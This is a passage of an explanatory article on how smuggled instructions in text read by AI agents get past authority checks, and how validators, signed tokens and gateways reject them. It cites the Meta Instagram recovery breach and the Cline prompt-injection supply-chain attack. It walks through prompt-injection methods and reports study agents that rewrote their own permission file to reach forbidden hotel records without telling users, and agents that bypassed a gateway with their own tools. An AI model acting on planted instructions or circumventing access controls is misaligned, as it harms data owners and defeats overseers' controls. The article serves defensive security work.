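# Smuggled Instructions and Payloads in AI Agents: How They Pass Authority Checks and How Validators Reject Them

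## Agents, authority and the validator

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it change things outside the conversation. It may send email, edit files, issue refunds or run programs, using permissions granted by a person or an organisation. Its work also requires it to read customers' messages, web pages, documents and the output of other programs, much of which is written by strangers. A stranger who has no right to cause a payment may therefore be able to write a sentence that an agent with payment permissions will later read.

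Authority is the right to cause a particular effect. It comes from a person, a role or a policy, never from the wording of a text. Smuggling means getting an unauthorised action, value or instruction accepted by giving it a form or route that the check does not examine. The usual defence is a validator, a component outside the model that decides whether a proposed action may take effect. A validator can work as designed and still miss the fact that determines whether an action is authorised.

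### How an agent acts

Definitions of "agent" vary. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. A developer supplies the model with a list of tools, each with a name and a schema that describes the arguments the tool takes and their types. When a task needs a tool, the model produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named operation with given arguments. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models. The developer's application, or for some tools Anthropic's own servers, runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. The model then continues, perhaps with another call, until it gives a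 final answer.

A validator can check a tool call after it is requested and before it is executed. If the developer's application runs the tools, it can inspect every call first. But when a tool runs on Anthropic's servers, as web search does, the operation has usually finished before the application receives the response, so the developer's main decision is whether to enable the tool.

An agent becomes vulnerable when a tool returns its result, because the text of a web page or an order record joins the same sequence of tokens (roughly, word fragments) that holds the developer's instructions and the user's request. Developers use role tags to mark which parts are the user's message and which are tool output, and they train models to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how closely a model's internal activations follow these tags in *Prompt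 Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained classifiers on the activations produced by identical text in different tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. When the researchers applied the classifiers to other text, they still responded to style. A passage that sounded like a user registered as user text even when it was tagged as tool output, so anyone who can imitate a user's style can exploit the confusion without controlling the tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

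Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's data separately, so the database cannot interpret the data as a command. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no counterpart to this fix. A model only ever predicts the next token, David C writes, and techniques for marking some text as data try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

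In indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in content that an agent reads while doing another person's task. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues planted instructions in material that a model was likely to retrieve. They found that Bing Chat, when reading a page open in the browser, responded to instructions on the page that the user could not see. In David C's example, a recruitment system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in theirs telling the system to approve it.

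### Hardy's compiler

David C recommends thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy described the incident in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory. The company's billing file was stored there too. A customer learned that file's name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

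Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer who started it and the staff who had licensed it to write in its directory, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file. No component had malfunctioned. Miller, Yee and Shapiro built on this diagnosis in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), defining a deputy as a program that must manage authorities from several sources, and a confused deputy as one that somebody has manipulated into using its authority inappropriately. They named the condition that makes this possible ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it, as in a building whose doors have no keys and open for any approved person who walks up.

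Hardy considered several fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in its own directory, but some people had good reason to send output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to update the list whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare did add a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) had defined a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may access the object it names. With capabilities, the customer gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a file name. The ticket both identifies the file and authorises writing to it, so a customer without a ticket for the billing file cannot make it the output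 file.

Most tool calls resemble the compiler's request before the repair. They identify their target by a name, such as an email address or an order number, while their permission comes from credentials that the agent always holds. The agent is harder to repair than the compiler, which had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model processes the user's request and the stranger's text in the same computation. David C therefore holds that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but can only limit the damage from a confusable one. According to a rule that the article takes from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model that processes a party's text should drop to that party's privileges while it does so.

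### A refund and three checks

In this example, a shop's customer-service agent can search products, read reviews and issue refunds. The refund tool takes an order number and an amount. Mara, who is signed in, asks whether other buyers have had trouble with a certain lamp's switch, and the agent reads the reviews. One reviewer, Leo, bought the lamp for £240, kept it, and has no claim to a refund. His review contains text that reads like an instruction from the shop to refund his order. The model produces a refund call with Leo's order number and the amount 240.

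The call is well formed, since the order number has the right number of digits and the amount is positive, so it passes. But a schema covers only names and types, not authority, as Santos-Grueiro (2026) observes in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*. The paper presents a validator that checks the source of each field, and it uses the term "authority laundering" for cases where a value that should count only as evidence directs a privileged action.

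The call also passes a check on whether this agent may use this tool, since refunds are part of its job. The shop could add a spending limit. An essay published by O'Reilly recommends that ordinary code, with no model in it, compare each proposed action with a fixed policy before it runs, whatever led the agent to propose it. In the essay's example, the code rejects an invoice payment of $1.2 million because the ceiling is $50,000. Recognising a disguised instruction is an open-ended task, but comparing a number with a limit gives a definite answer that doesn't depend on whether someone has fooled the model. Leo's £240 refund would still pass, though, because a shop that sells £240 lamps will have set its limit above that amount.

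To check whether the refund is authorised for this person, the validator takes the customer's identity from the login session and the order's owner from the shop's database. The session is Mara's, the order is Leo's, and the shop has no record of an approved return, so the validator refuses the refund. If it had relied on an "approved" field filled in by the model, Leo's review could have supplied that value too. The O'Reilly essay similarly argues that a model may extract an amount from an email, but the code must compare that amount with the system of record.

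Capabilities would help with part of this. If Mara's login gave the agent a ticket for only her own orders, the agent couldn't use Leo's order number. But a malicious review could target whatever order the current customer has open. The ticket would then be valid and the owner would match, even though Mara hadn't requested a refund and the shop hadn't approved one. So the last check has to establish both whose order it is and that somebody entitled to this refund asked for it.

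### Suggested and justified actions

In *AIRGuard*, Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) use the general term authority confusion for this failure, in which an agent "treats attacker-influenced content as sufficient justification for a ...". Their guard sits between an agent and its tools and decides on each call before it runs.

Their definition turns on the difference between a suggested and a justified action. They describe an action by its type τ, its target y and its expected effect e. Let H be everything the agent has read so far, and g the task together with the protected policy. Content in H can make an action Suggested(τ, y, e | H). Whether the action is Justified(τ, y, e | g, H) depends also on g, which the attacker does not control. Authority confusion is the step from the former to the latter without support from g, and the rule that AIRGuard should enforce is

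Execute(a) ⇒ Justified(τ, y, e | g, H).

It follows, as Qin and colleagues conclude, that neither correct arguments nor a plausible rationale makes a call legitimate. An email address can be valid, and can appear in a document the agent had good reason to read, but still belong to someone who should not receive the message. A stranger can describe a data transfer as an audit or a compliance step as easily as anyone else can. Leo's refund was illegitimate even though his order number was genuine and the request sounded like the shop, because nothing in Mara's question or the shop's policy called for a refund.

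Qin and colleagues compared putting AIRGuard's policy in the model's prompt with enforcing it outside the model, using GPT-5.4-mini on a benchmark of 100 malicious and 50 benign tasks. Without any defence, 22% of attacks produced the attacker's intended effect. Putting the policy in the prompt lowered this rate to 17%. Enforcing it outside the model lowered the rate to 4%, but the share of benign tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 86% to 75%. The comparison supports placing the check outside the model, though a business would notice the drop in completed tasks. AIRGuard also depends on judgement in places. On a different benchmark with two GPT models, 17 attacks got past it, and in 11 of them it had failed to recognise the decisive action as dangerous.

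### Five kinds of smuggled input

Leo's review is one instance of a wider family. What reaches a privileged action without authority tends to take one of these forms:

- A well-formed value that nobody verified, such as a contact address, passes a check that looks only at its format.
- A stranger's text starts a privileged action, because the agent acts on a channel that anyone can write to.
- Text that the human reader cannot see reaches the model, so the person approves one document while the agent reads another.
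- The checker and the executor interpret the same input differently, and the action that runs is not the action that the validator approved.
- A genuine sender's message claims more authority than the sender has, and a check of the sender's identity confirms only who sent it.

The kinds overlap, since the hidden instructions that Greshake and colleagues placed on web pages were also a stranger's text. Distinguishing them is still useful because a remedy for one often does nothing for another. For example, showing the user every hidden character on a page would not have stopped Leo, whose review was visible to everybody.

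### What a validator has to guarantee

A validator that applies the right check can still fail if an action can bypass it, or if it checks something other than what will run. Three requirements from computer security address these failures.

Complete mediation requires every route to an effect to pass through the validator. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among eight design principles and called it the primary underpinning of a protection system. If the shop's agent can also run database commands, a perfect check on the refund tool protects very little. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that AIRGuard cannot enforce its policy in frameworks that hide side effects inside tool servers or run generated code beyond the guard's reach, unless developers restructure those frameworks.

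Saltzer and Schroeder also warned against remembering the result of an earlier authority check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. A flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents, illustrates the problem. Researchers at the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025 that text an outsider had entered in a web form could later cause an agent to send customer data to an external server. According to the O'Reilly essay, the data went to a domain on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses. The domain's registration had lapsed, and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars. The control checked the domain's name against the list but did not detect that its owner had changed.

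Canonicalisation means converting an input to the one form in which it will be both checked and executed. Suppose a refund call gives the amount as "1.200". An English-language validator reads this as £1.20 and approves it, while payment software with German settings reads it as £1,200. The remedy is to convert the amount once to a whole number of pence, check that number, and pass the same number to the payment software. AIRGuard converts calls from different systems into a common description of capability, target, expected effect and influencing source, so one policy can cover tools with different names. But if the software then executed the original wording, the action it took could still differ from the one checked. Santos-Grueiro's design ties the approval to the canonical action, so that an approval for one action cannot be used for another.

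A validator that fails closed refuses whenever an input is unknown, malformed or impossible to check. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system denies access unless stated conditions permit it. They reasoned that an error in a rule granting permission tends to turn away a legitimate user, who complains, whereas an error in a list of forbidden things tends to let something through, perhaps unnoticed. If the shop's validator fails closed, no refunds go out while the order database is offline, even to customers who are owed them. AIRGuard reduces this problem somewhat with responses between allowing and blocking, such as asking the user or running a script in isolation first. It moves to a stricter response when its risk estimate is uncertain, and a low estimate does not permit an action outside the agent's authority.

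## The Instagram account-recovery assistant and the unverified email address

In March 2026 Meta released an AI support assistant that could answer questions and act on a user's account. Meta (2026) listed password resets among its actions, at first on Facebook and later on Instagram. Meta had begun offering the assistant to some people in the United States and Canada who could not log in. Its *Customer support* page also advertised help with changing contact information. A locked-out person has no login session to identify them, so the assistant needs another way to verify that they own the account.

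In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta wrote that on 31 May it discovered outsiders using an AI-assisted recovery tool, High Touch Support, to reset passwords on Instagram accounts. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April, about six weeks earlier, and list 20,225 people affected. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that intruders had briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force.

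### What the recovery system failed to compare

Someone using High Touch Support could ask for a password reset link and supply an email address. The system should have compared that address with the one on file for the account and rejected the request if they differed. Because of a bug, it did not compare them properly and sent the link to the supplied address, which could receive mail but had no connection with the account.

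Krebs on Security describes a slightly different sequence, in which the assistant linked the new address to the account and then sent a one-time code to that address. Both versions have the same weakness: opening a link or returning a code proves only that a person can read mail at an address, and here that person had chosen the address.

Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone, stopped the outsiders from logging in even though they could change the password. According to Krebs on Security, the people who publicised the method said it failed on accounts with this protection. The second factor worked because the owner had set it up beforehand, so nobody could replace it by typing something new into the conversation.

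Meta's figure of 20,225 covers users whose passwords had changed through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised party had probably entered. Its letter calls the Nebraska figure of 37 an upper bound because some of those people may have been owners recovering their own accounts, and SecurityWeek notes that the total may be too high for the same reason. But the count leaves out anyone whose password an outsider changed but whose two-factor authentication then blocked the login. Meta said it did not know what personal information the intruders had viewed, if any, though they could have read direct messages. It had not replied to a request for more detail when this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) appeared.

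### Two explanations and two repairs

According to Meta, "the tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended", and the bug was in "a separate code path". By this account, the assistant collected a request and passed it on, and ordinary software failed to reject it. On the day of the discovery, Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It then required a security check on the affected accounts. Before relaunching the tool, Meta will fix the recovery system so that it verifies the email address against existing account information before any reset begins. It is also reviewing similar recovery processes across its platforms.

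Willison (2026) thought the incident hardly qualified as prompt injection, and that Meta should never have connected a support bot to something that could complete an account takeover in one go. In *The Meta AI hack shows why agents shouldn't decide access*, Baran (2026) describes two failures. Nobody verified the requester's identity and, by Baran's account, the agent itself decided whether to grant access. Recovery processes used to follow fixed rules that someone could read and test, but a user can argue with a language model. Baran would therefore let the agent only request sensitive actions, and have a policy engine outside the model decide whether to allow each one. Baran's company, Cerbos, sells such software.

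Meta's letter supports the charge about identity better than the charge about the agent. If the letter's description is right, code outside the model was supposed to refuse the request, and persuading the assistant would have achieved nothing if that code had worked. An ordinary web form without the same check would also have sent the link to the stranger. A policy engine would have approved the reset too, unless someone had written a rule comparing the two addresses. Baran concedes that authorisation does not replace identity verification. Human staff would not obviously have done better, because people in customer support also fall for this kind of deception, as Ian Goldin of the security company Lumen told Krebs on Security.

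Still, "functioned as intended" is a generous description of a design that relied on a single comparison to stop a stranger from resetting someone's password. Meta did not explain in the letter how the address got from the conversation to the recovery code, so it is hard to tell how much the model determined. I would not base the case for external policy on this incident alone.

Removing the agent from recovery would have a drawback. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that people who had lost their accounts said they had no way to reach a human. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta claimed that the relative success rate of hacked-account recovery had risen by more than 30% in the United States and Canada that year, and linked faster recovery to AI. The figure predates the March release, so it is at most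 evidence for AI help in general.

Meta's narrower repair will also turn away some legitimate owners. An owner who has lost access to the old mailbox, or whose hijacker has already changed the address on file, has a good reason to supply a new address, but a strict comparison will reject it. These owners need another kind of proof, and code outside the model has to check that proof.

### Taking the choice away from the agent

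Comparing the supplied address with the one on file would have been enough here. In a safer design, the recovery tool accepts only the account name, and the server sends the link to the address on file. An outsider could still annoy the owner with unwanted reset emails, but couldn't supply their own address. For signed-in users, the server can also take their identity from the session, as the shop did when it refused Leo's refund.

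In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) describe a validator they built on this principle for their organisation's hotel-management service, which keeps many hotels' records in one database. The title refers to a confused deputy that relies on a language model to choose which of its powers to use, so no amount of testing can guarantee its choice.

In the usual design, a tool takes a hotel number as an argument and the server checks that the signed-in person may see that hotel. Let E(p) be the set of hotels that person p may see, and Rows(t) the records of hotel t. Whoever influences the agent's arguments can then reach

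Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), over all t in E(p),

which is every record of every hotel the person manages, even if the task concerns only one. The server makes its comparison correctly and the call passes. Meta's repair doesn't face this difficulty, because an account's own record settles which address is right. A manager of three hotels has three valid numbers, and no comparison with the record can reveal which one the manager meant.

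Baig and colleagues therefore removed the hotel number from the tools. An identity provider issues a signed token that lists the permitted hotels, and the server verifies the signature before using anything in the token. A gateway strips any other identity claim from the request. Code beneath the tools then restricts every database query to the permitted hotels, so a programmer writing a new tool can't forget to add the restriction.

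They ran 373 trials with eight model configurations to see what the missing argument changed. The user could see three hotels and was working in one. In 41 trials, the tool accepted a hotel number and the user's message gave an ordinary business reason for fetching another hotel's figures. Agents asked for the other hotel in 26 of those trials, and the server supplied the records each time. Three GPT-5.6 models declined in all 15 of their trials.

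Baig and colleagues count the 26 as leaks, which is debatable because the request was in the user's own message and the user was entitled to all three hotels' records. The failure was clearer when they planted an instruction in a guest's note that the tool returned. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it in 9 of 18 trials, and the server again supplied the other hotel's records.

A rule in the prompt against fetching other hotels' data reduced leaks under the business pretext to 0 in 33 trials, though with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 10%. With the argument removed, the server accepted no call for another hotel in any of the 56 trials that used the pretext. But in 12 of those trials the agent got the records anyway by replacing the list of permitted hotels, which the test setup kept in an ordinary file the agent could write to. None of these agents told the user. Removing the argument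 does little to protect the records if the agent can change the data the server uses instead. Signed tokens are meant to prevent this, because an agent can't produce the identity provider's signature.

Even the complete design restricts an agent only to what its user may see. When a user has to work in one of several hotels, a separate tool lists the permitted ones and the server checks the selection. If the agent selects the hotel, text it has read can again influence the choice.

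### Testing refusals

Baig and colleagues also gave the system inputs that it ought to refuse or treat as granting nothing. The main cases were these:

| Input | Response |
|---|---|
| An empty list of permitted hotels | No records |
| Text that is not a valid list | No records |
| A list with one valid hotel number and two invalid entries | No records |
| No token | Refusal |
| A malformed or expired token | Refusal |
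| A token altered to cover more hotels, without a new signature | Refusal |

They warn against reading too much into the mixed-list result. The system was supposed to drop the two invalid entries and keep the valid one. But the test user had no records at the hotel named in the valid entry, so the answer would have been empty even if the system had discarded the whole list. The test showed that invalid entries did not grant access, but it could not show that the valid entry survived, which other tests covered.

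A system can also refuse a whole list if any part of it is invalid. Baig and colleagues do this one step earlier, when the server reads the permissions in a token. Silently skipping a bad entry would narrow someone's access and look like a malfunction, so staff would be slow to recognise a security problem. The one exception is an entry that grants nothing, which an administrator could add with a misclick. Refusing the entire token for such an entry had locked a real user out of hotels they were entitled to see, so the server now skips the entry and records it. The server also accepts only one spelling of each hotel number, because names that looked different to an administrator had turned out to refer to the same hotel. In a further test, none of seven altered sets of permissions widened anyone's access.

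The paper acknowledges a gap in its tests of the login boundary. The server refused all seven missing, forged or otherwise invalid credentials, but the researchers did not test whether it would accept a valid one, so a server that refused everyone would also have passed. Separately, they fed one real user's permissions into the code behind that boundary and queried a copy of the production database. Every query returned only permitted hotels, and an unrelated set of permissions returned records for its own hotels. No single test covered both the login check and the filtering.

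Complete mediation is weaker in production than the design allows. The tools' database account can read every hotel's records, and access is restricted only by an application module that all queries are supposed to use. An automated analysis of the code found no tool that bypassed this module. In a stronger version, the database rejects unrestricted queries, but Baig and colleagues had tried that only on a local copy.

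Failing closed caused problems here too. In one large table, more than three quarters of the rows had no hotel number, so the restriction hid them from everyone. An agent asked for a total from that table could give a badly incomplete answer with no sign of an error.

### Rejecting fields that nobody defined

Removing a field from a tool's schema does little if the server still accepts requests that include it. Many servers ignore fields they don't recognise, but another component may read the original request, or a later version of the software may give the field a meaning. Suppose the shop's refund tool has no field for the customer's identity, but a call arrives with a false one attached. If the server ignores the extra field, it approves or refuses the refund on other grounds and leaves the false identity in the request, where the next program can read it. A server that enforces a strict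 schema rejects the whole call instead.

*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) gives an unusual reason for this strictness. The paper describes a service that approves or refuses agents' actions and records each decision in a signed log that nobody can later edit. To keep private data out of the log, software on the customer's side sends only what a policy needs, such as the domain of a recipient's email address instead of the full address. The log also records which definition of the action applied, including its fields and which of them a policy could have used, because an auditor needs that definition to interpret an old entry.

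If the customer's software could supply that definition, it could put a false one into the permanent record, and no auditor could tell that it was false. Oswal considers this worse than a wrong decision, which is at least visibly wrong. The server therefore takes the definition from its own registry. All five types of client request have strict schemas, so the server rejects any request that includes a definition.

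The developers had made the schemas strict for unrelated reasons, and at first the code had no explicit rule that this particular field must stay out, so they added a test for it. The more useful half of the test checks its own coverage by deriving the list of request types from the code and comparing it with the list of types under test. If a programmer adds a sixth type, the test fails until somebody covers it, whereas a list kept by hand would miss any type that nobody remembered to add.

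Meta's bug was in a code path separate from the tool, and hand-kept lists tend to omit such paths. Meta's review of similar recovery processes may find other bugs, but it happens only once, while a coverage check runs whenever the code changes. The coverage check would have helped Meta only if the underlying test also checked that an unknown address led to a refusal.

Tests like these can stop working without anyone noticing. Oswal reports 49 checks that compared automatically generated rules with a handwritten version. When the developers deleted the handwritten version, the checks kept passing because they were comparing the generator's output with itself. The developers replaced the checks with expected values written by hand. Baig and colleagues found an older test in their own code that recorded the same verdict whatever the database returned.

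The evidence for Oswal's design comes from the developers' own tests and a few private pilots, which did not measure how well it resists attackers. A strict schema would not have stopped the stranger's email address either, because Meta's tool was designed to take an email address as input. In Oswal's system, the customer's software computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the full request. The server never receives the full request, so it has to accept the digest without checking it. When an agent has to supply a value itself, the server needs either its own record to compare the value with or reliable evidence of where the value came from. Santos-Grueiro's validator checks the origin of each field's value.

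## The Cline release and the agent that read public issues

Anyone could talk to Meta's assistant, but it offered only a few actions. The developers of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, let the public start a much more capable agent. Cline's code is on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue, a public post that reports a bug or requests a feature. On 21 December 2025, the developers added an agent to sort and respond to new issues.

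The agent ran on GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs, called workflows, when something happens in a project. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue. The developers had given it shell access, so it could run programs on the machine hosting the job. The workflow copied the issue's title into the prompt of a Claude model, which made indirect prompt injection possible.

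The triage agent's job could edit issues on GitHub but not Cline's code, and it had no credentials for publishing new versions. But workflows in the same project can share a cache, which stores files so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. The job that published Cline's nightly test versions had publishing credentials and loaded files from this cache. A program started by the triage agent could leave altered files in the cache, and the publishing job would later load them.

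The credentials for nightly releases gave the same access as those for ordinary releases. Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that two of the registries that distribute Cline tie a credential to a publisher, and the third ties it to a package. Cline used the same publishers and package for both kinds of release.

### From a private report to an unauthorised release

Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw in late December and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. Over the next five weeks, Khan tried to reach Cline through its security address, a developer and the chief executive, but got only a ticket number in reply. Khan published the findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within half an hour and began replacing its publishing credentials.

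While replacing its credentials, Cline meant to revoke the one for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages, but deleted the wrong one. Staff then checked npm's management page, which listed no active credentials because that view didn't include the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they had valid Cline credentials, including one for npm. Khan passed the message on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all of them.

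At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving credential to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It stayed up for about eight hours. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that users had not asked for.

The GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) rates the severity as low. Likhith considers it more serious because OpenClaw runs permanently in the background with broad access to the user's machine. The low rating is reasonable for what this release did, but whoever held the credential could also have used it to publish a version that stole passwords.

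Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Likhith says it came from a user account and lacked the signed provenance record that earlier releases from Cline's automated pipeline had carried. The evidence for refusing the release was therefore available immediately, but npm still accepted uploads from anyone with the old credential.

### What is known about the attacker's route

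The flaw is well established. Khan reproduced the first stage of the attack in a copy of Cline's repository, where Claude ran the planted program in every attempt. Cline confirmed that the attack could reach its publishing credentials through the cache, and that someone used one of them on 17 February.

Any explanation of how that person obtained the credential is an inference. Cline's account describes what an attacker could have done through the triage agent and how the credential was used, but not how it was stolen. Khan had noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly publishing jobs between 31 January and 3 February, and they matched the traces left by a cache-tampering tool that Khan had released as open source. Khan thought the triage agent was the most obvious way in, but it was unclear whether the intruder had used it.

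In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used a public archive of GitHub activity to recover a deleted issue that an unknown account had opened on 28 January, 12 days before Khan's disclosure. The issue's title closely resembled tests that Khan had run in a repository that was public at the time. Bargury concludes with high confidence that this account stole Cline's credentials and later published the altered version.

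The dates fit, and the issue is strong evidence that someone tried the attack before the disclosure. The later steps are less certain. The files the issue relied on were gone, and Bargury produced no log of the theft and no direct evidence connecting the account to the release three weeks later. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* therefore describes the route as "reportedly exploited". It also includes a statement from Khan, who denies openly testing the flaw on Cline's own repository.

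### Where a check could have refused

Cline had turned off the check on who could start the agent. Anthropic's *Security* (2025), the documentation for the component that Cline used, says that by default only people with write access to a repository can start the agent. It describes the option to let everyone else start it as a significant security risk, and says to use that option only in workflows with extremely limited permissions.

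Many similar components don't let users control who may start them. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 1,033 AI-related components and found this control explicitly offered in only 21. However, 301 of the components don't use a language model, which makes the share a little less alarming. Wang and colleagues also traced text that outsiders could control across 13,392 workflows, and confirmed 496 cases in which it could steer an agent or a later script.

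In June 2026 GitHub (2026) introduced rules that let an organisation decide, for all its repositories, who may start workflows and which events may start them. GitHub's *About Actions policies* describes these rules as an allow list, still in public preview. But an agent for public issues is meant to serve strangers, so blocking them would defeat its purpose. The rules also don't examine the text of an issue. If a maintainer started the agent on a stranger's issue, the check would pass and the stranger's title would still reach the model.

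Checking which tools the agent can use is a better safeguard here. Sorting issues requires reading files and making a few changes to issues, and Khan advised Cline to allow only those actions. A validator could apply this limit to every run that an outsider starts, whatever the issue title contains. Cline conceded in its post-mortem that giving the model shell access while it read untrusted input amounted to giving every GitHub user shell access.

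Even if an agent has no tools, a stranger's text can influence later steps through the agent's answer. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a workflow in the repository of OpenAI's coding agent Codex had the agent read an issue and return a list of labels, which an ordinary script then applied. The script needs its own check, such as comparing each label with a fixed list.

The publishing credentials were the last thing a check could have protected. Khan recommended that jobs holding such credentials load nothing from a cache, and that nightly versions use separate package names and credentials that can't publish the main product. GitHub has since blocked the route through the shared cache. Under GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job can read but not write the main branch's cache if people other than the project's collaborators can trigger the event that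 started the job. A job that tries to write gets a warning and continues without saving, so a few harmless workflows run somewhat slower.

Before this change, the system lacked complete mediation because the triage job's read-only permission applied to Cline's code but not to the cache that supplied part of the publishing job's input.

Cline removed the triage agent and says any similar automation in future will be read-only and have no shell. Its publishing jobs no longer use the cache. It has also abolished long-lived npm credentials, so npm releases now come only from the automated pipeline, each with a signed record linking it to a particular version of the code. When staff revoke a credential, they now have to test that it no longer works instead of relying on a management page. An audit of all releases from 21 December to 17 February found no other unauthorised version. Cline was also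 setting up deadlines for answering security reports, which might have prevented the incident.

### aiAuthZ and the person behind the call

Cline's agent acted on new issues regardless of who had written them. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that ties each tool call to an identified person before deciding whether to allow it. The gateway runs on a separate machine that holds the policy and the secret keys, and the agent has no credentials for that machine. So a deceived agent can still request anything, but it can't change the policy or sign a message as someone else.

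Each user shares a secret key with the gateway. The user's software uses this key to compute a short tag, called an HMAC, over the user's name, the session, a fingerprint of the message, the time and a single-use random number. The gateway recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the tags differ, the time is more than 300 seconds off, or the random number repeats an earlier one. The first accepted message ties the session to its sender, so nobody else can submit messages in it. Every tool call must cite the latest accepted message, which expires after a while, so a call's authority comes from something a known person recently sent.

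The gateway then puts the call through three gates in a fixed order:

1. The role gate looks up whether the person's role (owner, member, guest or system) may use the tool. The supplied policy refuses any tool it doesn't list.
2. The argument gate checks the details of a permitted call, such as file paths, web addresses, message recipients and the size of a file to be written. A member may be allowed to fetch web pages, for example, but only from approved addresses.
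3. The rate gate limits how often a workspace may use each tool. Refused calls don't count towards the limit, so an attacker can't use up the allowance with calls that were bound to fail.

By default, only the owner can use shell, file or email tools. That rule would have stopped Cline's agent from running a program for a guest. But a stranger on GitHub has no key, so the workflow would have had to sign for them and assign a role. If the developers had let it sign as the owner, the stranger's issue title would have had the owner's authority and passed the role gate.

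Kodathala ran eight attack scenarios five times each on 15 models, and counted a scenario as a failure if the model made the dangerous call in any run. Among the models that completed all eight, the share of scenarios refused ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half. A classifier that looks for harmful content flagged only four of the eight, because the attacks read like ordinary requests. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached a tool. Kodathala admits that a policy which denies a tool will obviously block it, but argues that the result is valuable because the outcome no longer depends on the choice of model.

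Kodathala rebuilt nine cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks probing autonomous agents. The full gateway, which also checked identity, blocked all nine, while a version that checked only arguments blocked four. In the other five, an impostor asked for something the owner was entitled to do. Checking only arguments can't distinguish the impostor from the owner, so that version must either refuse both or allow both.

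Checking identity does not help when malicious text arrives during the authorised user's own task. Kodathala also ran the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which planted text tries to redirect an agent's work. Every call carried the real user's identity, so the gateway used a list of known payees to block seven calls that the planted text had prompted. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. Neither of the two models had let an attack succeed without a defence, so on these tasks the gateway reduced usefulness without lowering the attack success rate.

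The gateway also checks only the calls that pass through it. In tests with two agent systems that kept their own shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway. Kodathala supplies a program that checks configuration files for this mistake, and a network setup in which the agent can connect to the outside only through the gateway. The strongest remedy is for the gateway to hold passwords and other secrets and add them to a call only after approving it. A tool that bypasses the gateway then has no secrets to use. This would have suited Cline's publishing credentials if the publishing job had also needed the gateway's approval.

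### Tokens issued before the model runs

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, studies agents that keep written records between tasks and read them later. An attacker who can add a record may disguise it as an administrator's order, and the model must then decide whether to believe it. Leong found that models decide this poorly. GPT-5.5 never deleted files when a forged notice used alarming official language, but it deleted them in 84% of trials when a calm request described the deletion as routine maintenance. The calm request claimed no authority, so the model was apparently reacting to the tone and not checking who was entitled to ask.

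Leong therefore places two checks outside the model. The first screens incoming records. Every legitimate record carries an HMAC tag, and software rejects any record that has a missing or wrong tag, is too old, or has been used before.

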